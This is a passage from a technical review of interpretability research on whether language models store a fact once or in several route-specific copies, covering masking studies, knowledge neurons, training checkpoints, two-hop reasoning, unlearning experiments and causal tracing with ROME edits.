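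The 5% overlap between query forms is lower than the figure for neurons, but the two are not directly comparable, because Bayazit and colleagues used a much smaller model and their masks covered groups of facts and selected about 5% of the neurons. A fair comparison would repeat the search of Elhelo and colleagues on one fact and one query form with different random starts. If those masks also overlapped by only about 5%, we could not infer anything about the forms from the low overlap between them. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, in which researchers would exclude the parts that the first mask selected and search for a second mask for the same fact and form.

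Overlap also doesn't show whether two sets of parts do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits that looked different could largely replace one another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers identify a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. To test whether two sets of parts do the same thing, researchers would need to swap them and measure the effect.

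### Stored answers or specialized readers

Even if a mask isolates parameters that the model uses only for open questions, those parameters may not store "Paris". When the model is asked an open question about France's capital, they could retrieve the answer from a store shared with other routes. Switching them off would then block the open-question route without removing the fact.

Elhelo and colleagues reply that a reader used for only one fact in one form must already encode which fact that is, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. This fairly defends the claim that the parameters are task-specific, but the distinction matters a great deal for unlearning. Such a reader can encode "this is the question about France's capital" without encoding "Paris", so a developer who deletes it only suppresses the fact.

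The sufficiency test doesn't show whether the copied activity contains the answer or only identifies the missing country as France, which would let other parts of the model look up the capital. Testing other facts about France would help. Apart from a control for the two-step questions, the other facts in the study had the same relation and a different subject, such as the capital of Germany. A mask that weakened all of the model's facts about France in open questions could therefore have passed.

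To test whether parameters store an answer or read it from elsewhere in the model, researchers could teach two copies of a model different capitals for the same invented country. They could then locate the parameters that the first copy uses for open questions and transplant them into the second. If the second copy then gave the first copy's capital, the transplanted parameters would contain the answer. If it still gave the capital it had been taught, they would probably be reading the answer from elsewhere. If it gave neither, the result would be unclear, because parameters from separately trained copies may not work together.

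A second control would be to train the mask on open questions while protecting other facts but not other query forms. If the model then also failed multiple-choice questions about the fact, the easiest way to remove the fact would seem to involve parameters that both forms use. If it could still answer them without that protection, that would be much stronger evidence for separate copies than the current masks provide.

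In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used this approach on a different problem. They trained image models to find the odd one out among four pictures, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then trained a mask to find the weights needed to judge whether one shape was inside another, removed those weights, and tested the model on both "inside" and "touching". The mask's training did not reward preserving "touching" after the removal, so a loss limited to "inside" was a real finding. Many of their image and language models showed such selective losses, though few separated the two judgements perfectly.

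The data for a partial version of this test may already exist. Elhelo and colleagues compared pairs of query forms by training masks that each protected only one other form, and they reported the effect on that form. The same masks could be run on the forms they didn't protect.

Bayazit and colleagues ran a similar test with wording. They trained each mask on one phrasing of a set of facts and tested it on 20 others. Only part of the damage carried over. On the original phrasings, perplexity more than tripled, rising by an average of 379 from about 170. On the new phrasings, it rose by 492 to 916 from about 3,200, an increase of roughly 15% to 28%. However, GPT-2 predicted the facts so poorly under the new phrasings to begin with that there was little knowledge to remove. The masks also covered only the upper half of the layers, so they couldn't have included a shared representation of the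 subject in the early layers.

### Neurons that change with the wording

The idea that a fact's location depends on the question predates the work on masks. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied *knowledge neurons*, the feed-forward neurons that standard methods identify as responsible for an answer. They located these neurons separately for several rewordings of the same fill-in-the-blank sentence. For 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B, all three methods they tried found very few neurons shared between wordings.

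For those facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. The success rate was 4%, compared with 30% for the remaining facts. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the rate to 40% but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues explain this with *query localization*, the view that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. When they weakened the relevant attention, the activity of the selected neurons fell, while that of other neurons hardly changed.

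All of these wordings belonged to one query form, yet even for the facts that Chen and colleagues classed as consistent, only 16% to 19% of neurons appeared under more than one wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a similar result for a grammatical task, where different sentence templates led to different circuits. If different neurons always meant different copies, a model would need a new copy for nearly every rewording, which is hard to believe. A difference between two query forms is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between two wordings of the same form.

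In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), Chen and some of the same colleagues introduced the term *degenerate knowledge neurons* for sets of neurons that can each express the same fact. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), suppressing some of a fact's sets in GPT-2 lowered the probability of the right answer by 9% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 56%. These sets are redundant stores rather than copies tied to query forms. Such redundancy can still hide a part's role when researchers switch off only that part, and so can the backup attention heads that Yavuz mentions.

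### How shared subjects and separate routes fit together

The entity cells and the masks are compatible in the mixed case, where query forms share the early processing of the subject and separate later. An entity cell for France would serve every query form. Later neurons and attention heads would respond to the combination of France, "capital" and the query form, and help produce "Paris", an option letter or "True", depending on the form.

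Each study's search criteria would have excluded what the other study found. Elhelo and colleagues penalized damage to other query forms, so their search would have excluded an entity cell for France. Yona and colleagues favoured neurons that respond to a subject whatever the attribute, which would have ruled out a neuron that responds only to France's capital. No model appears in both studies, so some models may mostly share fact representations across routes while others mostly keep separate copies.

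An open question and a multiple-choice item necessarily share some computation if they begin with the same text. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at a token depend only on the text up to that point. If both prompts begin with "What is the capital city of France?" and the options come afterwards, the model does exactly the same computation at the word "France" in every layer, and the two forms can differ only at tokens after the shared text.

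In the Stephen King example, any change that unlearning makes at the token "King" is the same for the open and multiple-choice forms if the text before it is the same. If the model still picks 1947 from a list, either the birth year is still available at that token or the model finds it later. For example, after reading King's name, the model may recognize "1947" as his birth year when it reaches that option. An association from the year back to the person could be a second copy of the fact, and training on open questions might leave it intact.

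Two-step questions give another reason to expect second copies. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) covers questions such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" The model has to look up Bob's boss, then that person's best friend. It passes through its layers only once per token, so the second lookup has to happen in later layers than the first and can't use a table of relationships stored in the early layers. The model may need another copy of the table in the later layers.

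Storing a second copy of the relationship table takes more space, but less than memorizing every answer. Naming one of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits, so a table of 10 relationships per person needs 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 bits, and two copies need 200,000. Memorizing the answer to every two-step question needs 1,000 × 10² × 10 = 1,000,000 bits. If the model writes down the name of Bob's boss before continuing, it can use the first table again, which may be another reason why written reasoning recovers facts.

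The masks fit this argument fairly well, since questions in which the target fact was the second step had the lowest entanglement score of any form, at 0.08. The results Dai and colleagues got by moving vectors between layers fit it too, because two-step questions improved when the information about the subject arrived at a different depth. So there is a structural reason to expect separate copies for two-step questions, but no such reason for open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, which both need only one lookup.

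To find where an open question and a multiple-choice item begin to be processed differently, researchers could ask the model an open question about Germany's capital and save the vector from one layer at the final position, where the model prepares its answer. They could then insert that vector into a multiple-choice item about France that lists both Paris and Berlin. If the model chose the letter for Berlin, the multiple-choice route would be able to use an answer that the open-question route had found. Repeating this at each layer would show at which layers the two routes are compatible.

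If the model wrote "Berlin" instead of a letter, the vector would have carried the answer format along with the answer, and an earlier layer might work better. Even a success would show only that the two routes use the same kind of vector, which they could still produce with different parameters. To test for this, researchers would also need to switch off the parts of the model that produced "Berlin" for the open question and check whether it could still choose "Berlin" from a list.

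## How training produces one representation or several

Researchers can test the predictions about the order of learning with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If the model stores each fact only once, a fact it learns in one query form should immediately be available in every other form it has mastered.

### Facts that arrive late

Elhelo and colleagues call the shared-store prediction the *co-emergence hypothesis* and write it as an inequality:

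E(fact, form) ≤ max(E(fact, other forms), E(form))

E(fact, form) is the training step at which the model first retrieves the fact in a given query form. E(fact, other forms) is the earliest step at which it retrieves the fact in any other form, and E(form) is the step at which it masters the given form in general. Suppose a model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 80,000 and masters multiple choice at step 99,000. If the model uses one stored copy of the fact for both forms, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

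They checked this on 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A hundred came from the main stage of pretraining, about 14,000 steps apart, and five came from later stages. The test covered 230 facts in six query forms, with ten phrasings per form. A fact counted as retrieved once the average probability of the right answer passed 0.6, on a scale where guessing is 0 and certainty is 1. A form counted as mastered once the model retrieved 25% of its facts. They excluded cases that couldn't test the prediction, such as the form in which a fact first appeared, which left 1,031 fact-form pairs.

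In 47.9% of the pairs, the fact arrived late or never arrived. For the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, the figure was 50.3%. The rate in the smaller model depended a good deal on the form:

| Query form | When the model mastered it | Facts that arrived on time |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
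| Choosing the option that is *not* correct | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | After the main stage | 65.3% |

Facts also carried over better from sentence completion to other forms than from picking or rejecting options. When the model could already complete a sentence with a fact, the fact arrived on time in other forms in 62% to 94% of cases. When it could already pick the fact from a list or reject a wrong option, the range was only 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false statements.

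### Late facts with only one store

A late fact is evidence against a store from which the model can retrieve facts equally well in every form. It is weaker evidence against a single store, because the test counts a form as mastered once the model can retrieve only a quarter of the facts in that form.

In the one-store toy model, log-odds equal access strength times the strength of the stored fact. Suppose four facts have strengths of 2.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, route A has access strength 2, route B has access strength 1, and a fact counts as retrieved when its log-odds are at least 2. On route A, the log-odds are 5, 3, 2.4 and 2.2, so the model retrieves all four facts. On route B, it retrieves only the strongest. That is 25% of the facts, so route B counts as mastered and the other three facts count as late. The violation rate on route B is therefore 75%, even though the model stores each fact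 only once.

Changing the 0.6 threshold doesn't remove this problem, since it also changes the point at which a form counts as mastered. Elhelo and colleagues tried other thresholds. The rate stayed at 49% to 51% for the smaller model but fell to 33.5% for the larger one at a threshold of 0.8, which left only about two-thirds as many pairs. Raising the 25% requirement would be a better check. If facts still often arrived late in forms where the model could retrieve 90% of them, unequal access would be a much less convincing explanation.

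The thresholds aren't equally demanding either. A rescaled value of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 60% on an open question, 70% on an item with four options and 80% on a true-or-false statement. In sentence completion, a model can correctly continue "The capital city of France is" with "located" or "one of", which takes probability away from "Paris" even if the model can easily retrieve it. This may be part of the reason completion has the lowest rate in the table. The inequality also treats a fact that arrives one checkpoint late the same as one that never arrives.

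The difference between directions fits unequal access quite well. A fact strong enough to pass in a harder form should usually pass in an easier one too, but a weak fact may pass only in the easier one. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one.

Their data could support a sharper test. If each fact has one strength and each form has one level of access, the model should start getting the facts right in the same order in every form. Suppose it gets the capital of France right before the capital of Chad in open questions, but after it in fill-in-the-blank sentences. A single strength per fact could not produce both orders. If there were many such reversals, more than noise would cause, they would be better evidence for separate copies than the 47.9%.

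### The interaction between fact and form

Their statistical test for an interaction between fact and task, which reached 23% of the variance in the final model, has a similar weakness, since the one-store toy model also produces an interaction. The figures from earlier checkpoints add some detail:

| Share of variance explained by | Early pretraining | End of main stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
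| Query form | 84% | 60% | 3% |
| Fact | 3% | 10% | 35% |
| Interaction of fact and form | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| Phrasing within a form | 9% | 19% | 39% |

Early in training, form explains nearly all the variance, because the model can handle some forms and not others. Later, the forms become about equally easy on average, but particular facts still do better in particular forms. This interaction between fact and form is real, since random variation between phrasings would produce an interaction of only about 3% with this many facts, forms and phrasings. But phrasing explains more of the variance than the interaction does, and few people would conclude from this that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for every phrasing.

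Part of the interaction may come from the scale. The researchers added 0.0000001 to the rescaled probability and took the logarithm. On a four-option item, a fall from 26% to 25% brings the rescaled probability to zero and lowers this logarithm by about 12. On an open question, a fall from 98% to 97% lowers it by 0.01. A few facts near the level of guessing could therefore strongly affect the result. Using raw probabilities avoids that problem and gives a larger interaction, 41%, but the forms then have different ranges, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 50% on a two-option item.

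The toy model suggests a fairer version. If log-odds are access times strength, their logarithm is a sum:

log(g × v) = log g + log v

A researcher could run the same test on the logarithm of the log-odds, for facts where the log-odds are positive. Any interaction that remained would be evidence against the idea that each fact has one strength and each form has one level of access.

### When two languages share a store

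The OLMo results come from real pretraining, where nobody controls how often a fact appears in each form. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) used a less realistic setup that let them control this. They trained small transformers from scratch, typically with about 2 million parameters, on the years and cities of birth and death of invented people. They wrote these facts in two artificial "languages", each a set of sentence templates with its own words. Names, cities and years were written the same way in both.

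Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers tested whether the models could recall facts from the second group in the other language. Success is good evidence of a shared store, because the training data never stated those facts in the other language, so the models had nothing from which to learn a second copy. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy across languages ranged from 40% to 100%.

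To see what separated the good models from the bad ones, Blum and colleagues defined a *unification score*:

unification = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X and Y are the model's internal vectors for the same fact in the two languages, just before it gives the answer, and sim is average cosine similarity. If the similarity between phrasings is 0.9 within a language and 0.72 across languages, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the vectors no more than changing the phrasing does.

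The score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. A second version, which correlated at 0.94, compared gradients instead of vectors to measure whether facts in the two languages push the same parameters in the same direction. This version is more relevant to unlearning, which also works through gradients. The correlations alone don't prove that similar vectors cause good recall, since models that had seen more facts in both languages also did better on both measures.

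The researchers then changed the training data to find out what keeps languages apart. They argue that a model separates two languages if it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts, and that this depends on two properties:

- **Informativeness.** Language is informative if it helps to predict the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model that recognizes Spanish can guess better before it knows anything about the person. The researchers added the same new facts to the data in two ways, either evening out how often each answer appeared in the two languages or exaggerating the differences. Recall across languages was better with the even data, including when no fact appeared in both languages.
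- **Ease of recognition.** With a tokenizer that splits text into words, almost every word gave the language away. Splitting text into single letters made the languages harder to recognize, and recall across them improved. When the researchers put one language in capitals, which made recognition easier again, recall got worse.

Sharing can differ between facts even within one model. One of their models recalled both years and cities perfectly within a language, but across languages it recalled only years perfectly. A finding about one relation may therefore not apply to another.

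In four recent open models, the more vocabulary a language shared with English, the more consistently the model tended to answer factual questions across the two languages (the average correlation was 0.69). Ease of recognition could also help explain why forgetting carries over better between languages that share a script.

If the theory also applies to question formats, open questions and multiple choice should separate more readily than two languages do. A multiple-choice item is very easy to recognize, and its format reveals a lot about the answer, which is always a letter. However, Blum and colleagues didn't test formats, and their languages differed only in their templates. The closest evidence is Howe and Wingate's experiment with biographies and questions, in which adding the second format badly damaged recall in the first.

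### One fact at two depths

Most other experiments on how models store facts use fine-tuning to add new facts to a pretrained model. This lets researchers control exactly what the training text contains about each fact, but the model may store these facts differently from those it learned in pretraining.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught a 32-layer version of OLMo-7B two kinds of invented fact. The model could use facts like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" as the first step in working out which language people in John Doe's city speak. It could use facts like "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" as the second step in naming the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. In each case, the model already knew the fact needed for the other step.

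They measured the rank of the right answer among all possible answers, where 0 is the best rank and guessing averages about 9.5. To find out where a fact could be stored, they froze some layers so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the whole model and then reset some layers to their original values, to see where ordinary training had stored the fact.

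| What happened to the layers | "Lives in" fact | As first step | "Mayor" fact | As second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 frozen | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 frozen | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24 reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| No fine-tuning | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

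The model still learned both kinds of fact perfectly with the early layers frozen, but it could hardly use a new fact as the first step in answering a longer question. When the late layers were frozen instead, it also learned the facts but could hardly use one as the second step. Either part of the model can hold a fact well enough to answer a direct question, but where the fact is held determines which longer questions the model can answer.

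The resets are closer to the situation in unlearning. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mayors, removing the changes to the last eight layers barely affected answers to direct questions (0.10) but ruined answers to two-step questions (6.30). Removing the changes to the first 24 layers left two-step answers as they were (1.85) and did only modest harm to direct ones (0.95). Training had therefore stored the fact in both sets of layers. For direct questions, the changes to the first 24 layers alone gave nearly perfect recall, and the changes to the last eight alone gave fairly good recall. This is strong evidence that a model can hold two copies of one fact that serve different queries. An unlearning method that changed only the late layers would leave the model able to answer the direct question.

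The "lives in" facts were less evenly spread. Resetting the early layers raised their rank to 5.10, so they were stored mostly in those layers. The experiment used only 20 names, and the model's ability to answer two-step questions depended heavily on the learning rate. That ability was also less reliable in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.

### Learning to read a store, or making another copy

Feng and colleagues also studied what determines whether a model connects a new kind of question to a stored fact. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger" if the tiger was Tokyo's animal. They trained the model on such facts and their implications in different orders, then taught it "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could infer the matching "wug" facts.

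The model could often infer the implications for new people when the original facts came first or were mixed with the implications. It did much worse when the implications came first, even though it had learned all the training sentences. This makes sense, because a model trained on text about John Doe and the tiger before it has learned about John Doe and Tokyo has no stored fact to use, so it has to memorize the implication separately. If the fact is already stored, the model can reduce its error by learning to use it, and can then do the same with facts about other people.

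A second experiment shows that a model can do both at once. The researchers took the weight change from learning the implications and added it to a model that had learned different pairings of people and cities. The implications of those pairings improved in rank from 9.13 to 1.13, so the change must have contained a general way of getting from a stored city to an animal. But the original implications also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, although they no longer followed from anything the model had learned. The change apparently also contained partial copies of the original answers.

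Pretraining data mixes biographies, quizzes and lists in no particular order, which resembles the mixed condition. That would favour a shared representation over route-specific copies, at least for types of question common enough for a model to learn the general method.

### Retrieving a new fact at the subject or at the end

A single query form can also have more than one way to retrieve a fact. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran test sentences through the original model, but swapped in the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. At each token t, for each component c:

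weights of c at t = fine-tuned weights if c is selected at t, original weights otherwise

Activation patching replaces a vector, including everything earlier layers have added to it, while grafting changes only the next computation. Grafting therefore lets researchers distinguish a component that retrieves the fact from one that passes it on.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. In *enrichment*, the model adds the new information to its representation of the actor at the name. In *recall*, it retrieves the information at the last token, which it can do even if the name's representation contains nothing from fine-tuning. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than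 in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

Retrieving a fact at both the actor's name and the last token doesn't require two copies, because the model applies the same weights at every token and could use the same parameters in both places. Nief and colleagues partly addressed this by grafting individual components. For Gemma and Llama 3, most of the recall at the last token came from the feed-forward layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the model. Together with the layer resets, this makes it plausible that fine-tuning writes a fact at more than one depth. However, they scored an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable tokens, so a correct score doesn't mean that the model would have given the right name.

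The experiment also relied on the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" usually fails to learn "B is A". If every training sentence names Werner Herzog before Nicolas Cage, the model may fail to name Herzog when the question starts with Cage. Nief and colleagues used this to make pairs of models trained on the same kind of sentence, where only one model in each pair had learned the fact in the direction being tested.

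So fine-tuning doesn't produce a store that works for queries in both directions. A model that has learned both directions has probably learned them from separate examples, and unlearning one could easily leave the other intact. Success on reversed multiple-choice items is weak evidence against this, because a model that sees both names can start from each option and check the fact in the direction it has learned.

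### Why two-step questions need a second copy

Some experimental evidence supports the argument that a transformer must store a fact twice to use it in both steps of a two-step question. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to other people. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer stores about 2 bits per parameter, so the number of parameters a model needs to learn the facts suggests how many copies of them it stores.

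With 10,000 people, a single table of these relations would fit in about 1.1 million parameters. Two tables would need 2.3 million, and memorizing the answer to every two-step question would need 19 million. (These figures leave out the people's names and other details.)

The capacity measurements best fitted models that stored two tables, or one table when the models wrote out the intermediate step. The models answered new two-step questions correctly only if they had seen each of the two facts in the same position in other two-step questions. The capacity evidence is indirect because it also depends on the figure of 2 bits per parameter, and these models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on simple questions. Probes did not find the intermediate answers.

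Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why learning a fact by itself isn't enough for a model to use it in two-step questions. They trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts, some of which also appeared within two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, but failed, however long training lasted, if it had seen that fact only by itself.

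On a simple question, the lower layers found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only turned it into output, a step that a single matrix could reproduce almost exactly. Because the answer was already available, training did not teach the upper layers the fact. On a two-step question, the lower layers handled the first step, which left the upper layers to do a lookup they had never learned.

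Two changes improved performance. In one, the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. In the other, they gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so each input passed through the same weights twice. The model then performed well on every kind of two-step question. Sharing the weights let one stored copy serve both steps, so the need for a second copy seems to come from the design of the ordinary transformer rather than from the facts themselves.

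However, putting the facts in the right layers isn't enough. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Four models, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance unless they reasoned in writing. The researchers then forced Llama 3 to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in the layers above, so that the two lookups would be in the right order, but it still failed.

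One possible reason, based on work by Zhang and colleagues, is that the upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from training text that contained the word "Hay". In the two-step question, those layers would have to recognize Hay from an internal vector that the lower layers produced, which may look quite different.

### Fine-tuned facts and pretrained facts

The same models could often combine the two facts when one came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues also got correct answers when both facts were new but had appeared in the same training document.

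The contrast suggests that models can use pretrained facts in more ways than fine-tuned ones. A model has read about Python in a wide range of contexts, including many where another fact led to it, and may have learned a fact about it at several layers or in a form that many routes can use. Either would explain the result. So it isn't clear whether experiments on fine-tuned facts exaggerate the separation between routes or understate the number of copies because the model trains on so little text about each fact.

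The co-emergence results concern facts from pretraining, and many of those facts were still slow to generalize from one form to another. But most of the other evidence for copies at different depths comes from facts that researchers added later, or from small models trained on nothing else. A developer who wants to remove Stephen King's birth year therefore can't assume that a model stores it the same way as a fact about an invented mayor.

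### Repeated and varied statements

The variety of the training text affects how flexibly a model can use a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models on either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

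They graded answers both strictly, on whether they answered the question, and leniently, on whether they at least stated the fact. An answer that said Zorvathine melts in the cold, but didn't conclude that a Zorvathine container can't hold liquid nitrogen, would pass only the lenient grading. With repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often recite a fact they couldn't use. The gap was 3 to 4 points with varied examples.

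Longer training on the repeated statement didn't help. Training only on varied restatements and simple recall questions narrowed the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the models didn't need to see the conclusions in advance. Varied training appears to let models use one fact to answer kinds of question that the training didn't contain, which is hard to explain if each kind needs its own copy of the fact.

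Variety in later training also protected earlier facts. The researchers taught a model 20 facts one after another. At the end, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. To find out whose variety mattered, they changed the training for one fact and for the ten facts after it separately:

| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
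|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the original fact survived depended on the later training text. Varied training for the fact itself made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, so the size of the change may explain some of the damage.

Much of this forgetting looks like suppression. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. The narrow training seems to have pushed the model towards its newest answers without removing the older ones. Refusal training also repeats a narrow set of responses, so it could plausibly block older facts similarly.

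The 69% may overestimate what survived. Training on many invented statements could make any such statement more probable, including ones the model never read. Comparing with unread statements would show the size of this effect. O'Neill and colleagues also caution that they didn't show anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

### How training text affects later unlearning

If varied text produces a more widely shared representation, facts learned from it should be easier to unlearn across wordings. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this with invented people and authors. They taught models each fact in either one wording or three, unlearned some of the facts, and tested the models on wordings not used in training or unlearning.

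Their main measure compares how fast the model loses the target facts with how fast it loses the others, after scaling both to start at 1. A value of 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate, and higher values mean forgetting is more selective. With gradient ascent on the original training text, varied wording raised this value from 0.52 to 0.60 for the model Gemma 2 2B.

Across all models and methods, training on varied wordings did as well as or better than training on one wording in 44 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons come from only 24 pairs of runs, each counted once on the scaled measure and once on another that uses the unscaled scores. All four exceptions were on the scaled measure. Models trained on varied wordings had also learned the facts better to begin with. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.68 on new wordings after varied training and 0.47 after training on one wording.

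The result fits a shared representation, because the same training that made facts available in new wordings also made forgetting carry over to those wordings. But the wordings all used one query form, either statements or questions with written answers. No one has tested whether learning a fact in varied forms would also make it easier to remove from multiple-choice answers.

Facts learned from the same passage are harder to unlearn separately. When Wu and colleagues taught the models short biographies containing many facts each, then tried to unlearn some of them, most values were close to 0.5, meaning that the models lost the facts they were supposed to keep about as fast as the targets. Rewriting each biography as separate sentences, one per fact, raised the values by 0.09 to 0.14. Unlearning everything about a person at once also worked better than unlearning selected facts.

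This is a different kind of sharing from the one that would help a developer, in which the model uses one representation of King's birth year for every query form and keeps it separate from its representations of his novels. Text that states the year in many ways encourages the model to use a single representation, but biographies that mention the year and the novels together seem to discourage it from keeping the two separate. Pretraining data contains plenty of both kinds of text. These experiments cover only fine-tuned facts, so they can't show which kind has the greater effect on a fact as widely repeated as King's birth year.

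## Changing the located store and checking every route

Researchers who think they know where a model stores a fact can change only that place, then ask for the fact in every query form. This is the most direct test of the two explanations because it acts on the supposed store itself. If the answers change in every form, that would point to a shared store, while a change in only one form would point to separate copies.

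A successful change is hard to interpret. Later work showed that it often doesn't prove the researchers found where the fact is stored, although early work treated it as proof.

### Causal tracing and ROME

The approach goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced *causal tracing*. It is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model:

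1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every internal vector.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one of the original vectors and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward layers, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve the fact as the model processes the end of the name.

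They tested this by changing one of those layers with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a feed-forward matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern of activity for a subject, into a value. It searches for a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then sets

new W = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Without C, another subject's key is unaffected if it is at right angles to k, and gets half the change if it has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it.

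After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one on all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of rewordings. The preference was weaker on the rewordings, where the average gap in probability between the new and old answers was 62.7 points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. The edit also changed what the model wrote about related facts. For example, after an edit that gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

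These prompts were all text for the model to continue, so the results don't show whether the model would use the new fact to answer a multiple-choice question. The edits also worked in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" did not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", and Meng and colleagues needed a separate edit to change the second completion.

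### Why a working edit doesn't locate a fact

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within those layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were even slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

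Tracing may have predicted editing success poorly partly because success varied so little. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the study also included other tasks, such as *fact erasure*, which resembles unlearning because it lowers the probability of the true answer. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success.

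Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the log-odds of the right answer. An edit at layer 20 that subtracts 8 brings the total to −4 without changing layer 10. A route that reads the running total at layer 15 would still have access to the fact.

So a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in the edited layer. Causal tracing could still be right because, as Hase and colleagues point out, it measures where the model's activity carries information about a fact, not where a change has the most effect. We can't tell from either finding whether the model has one copy of the fact or several.

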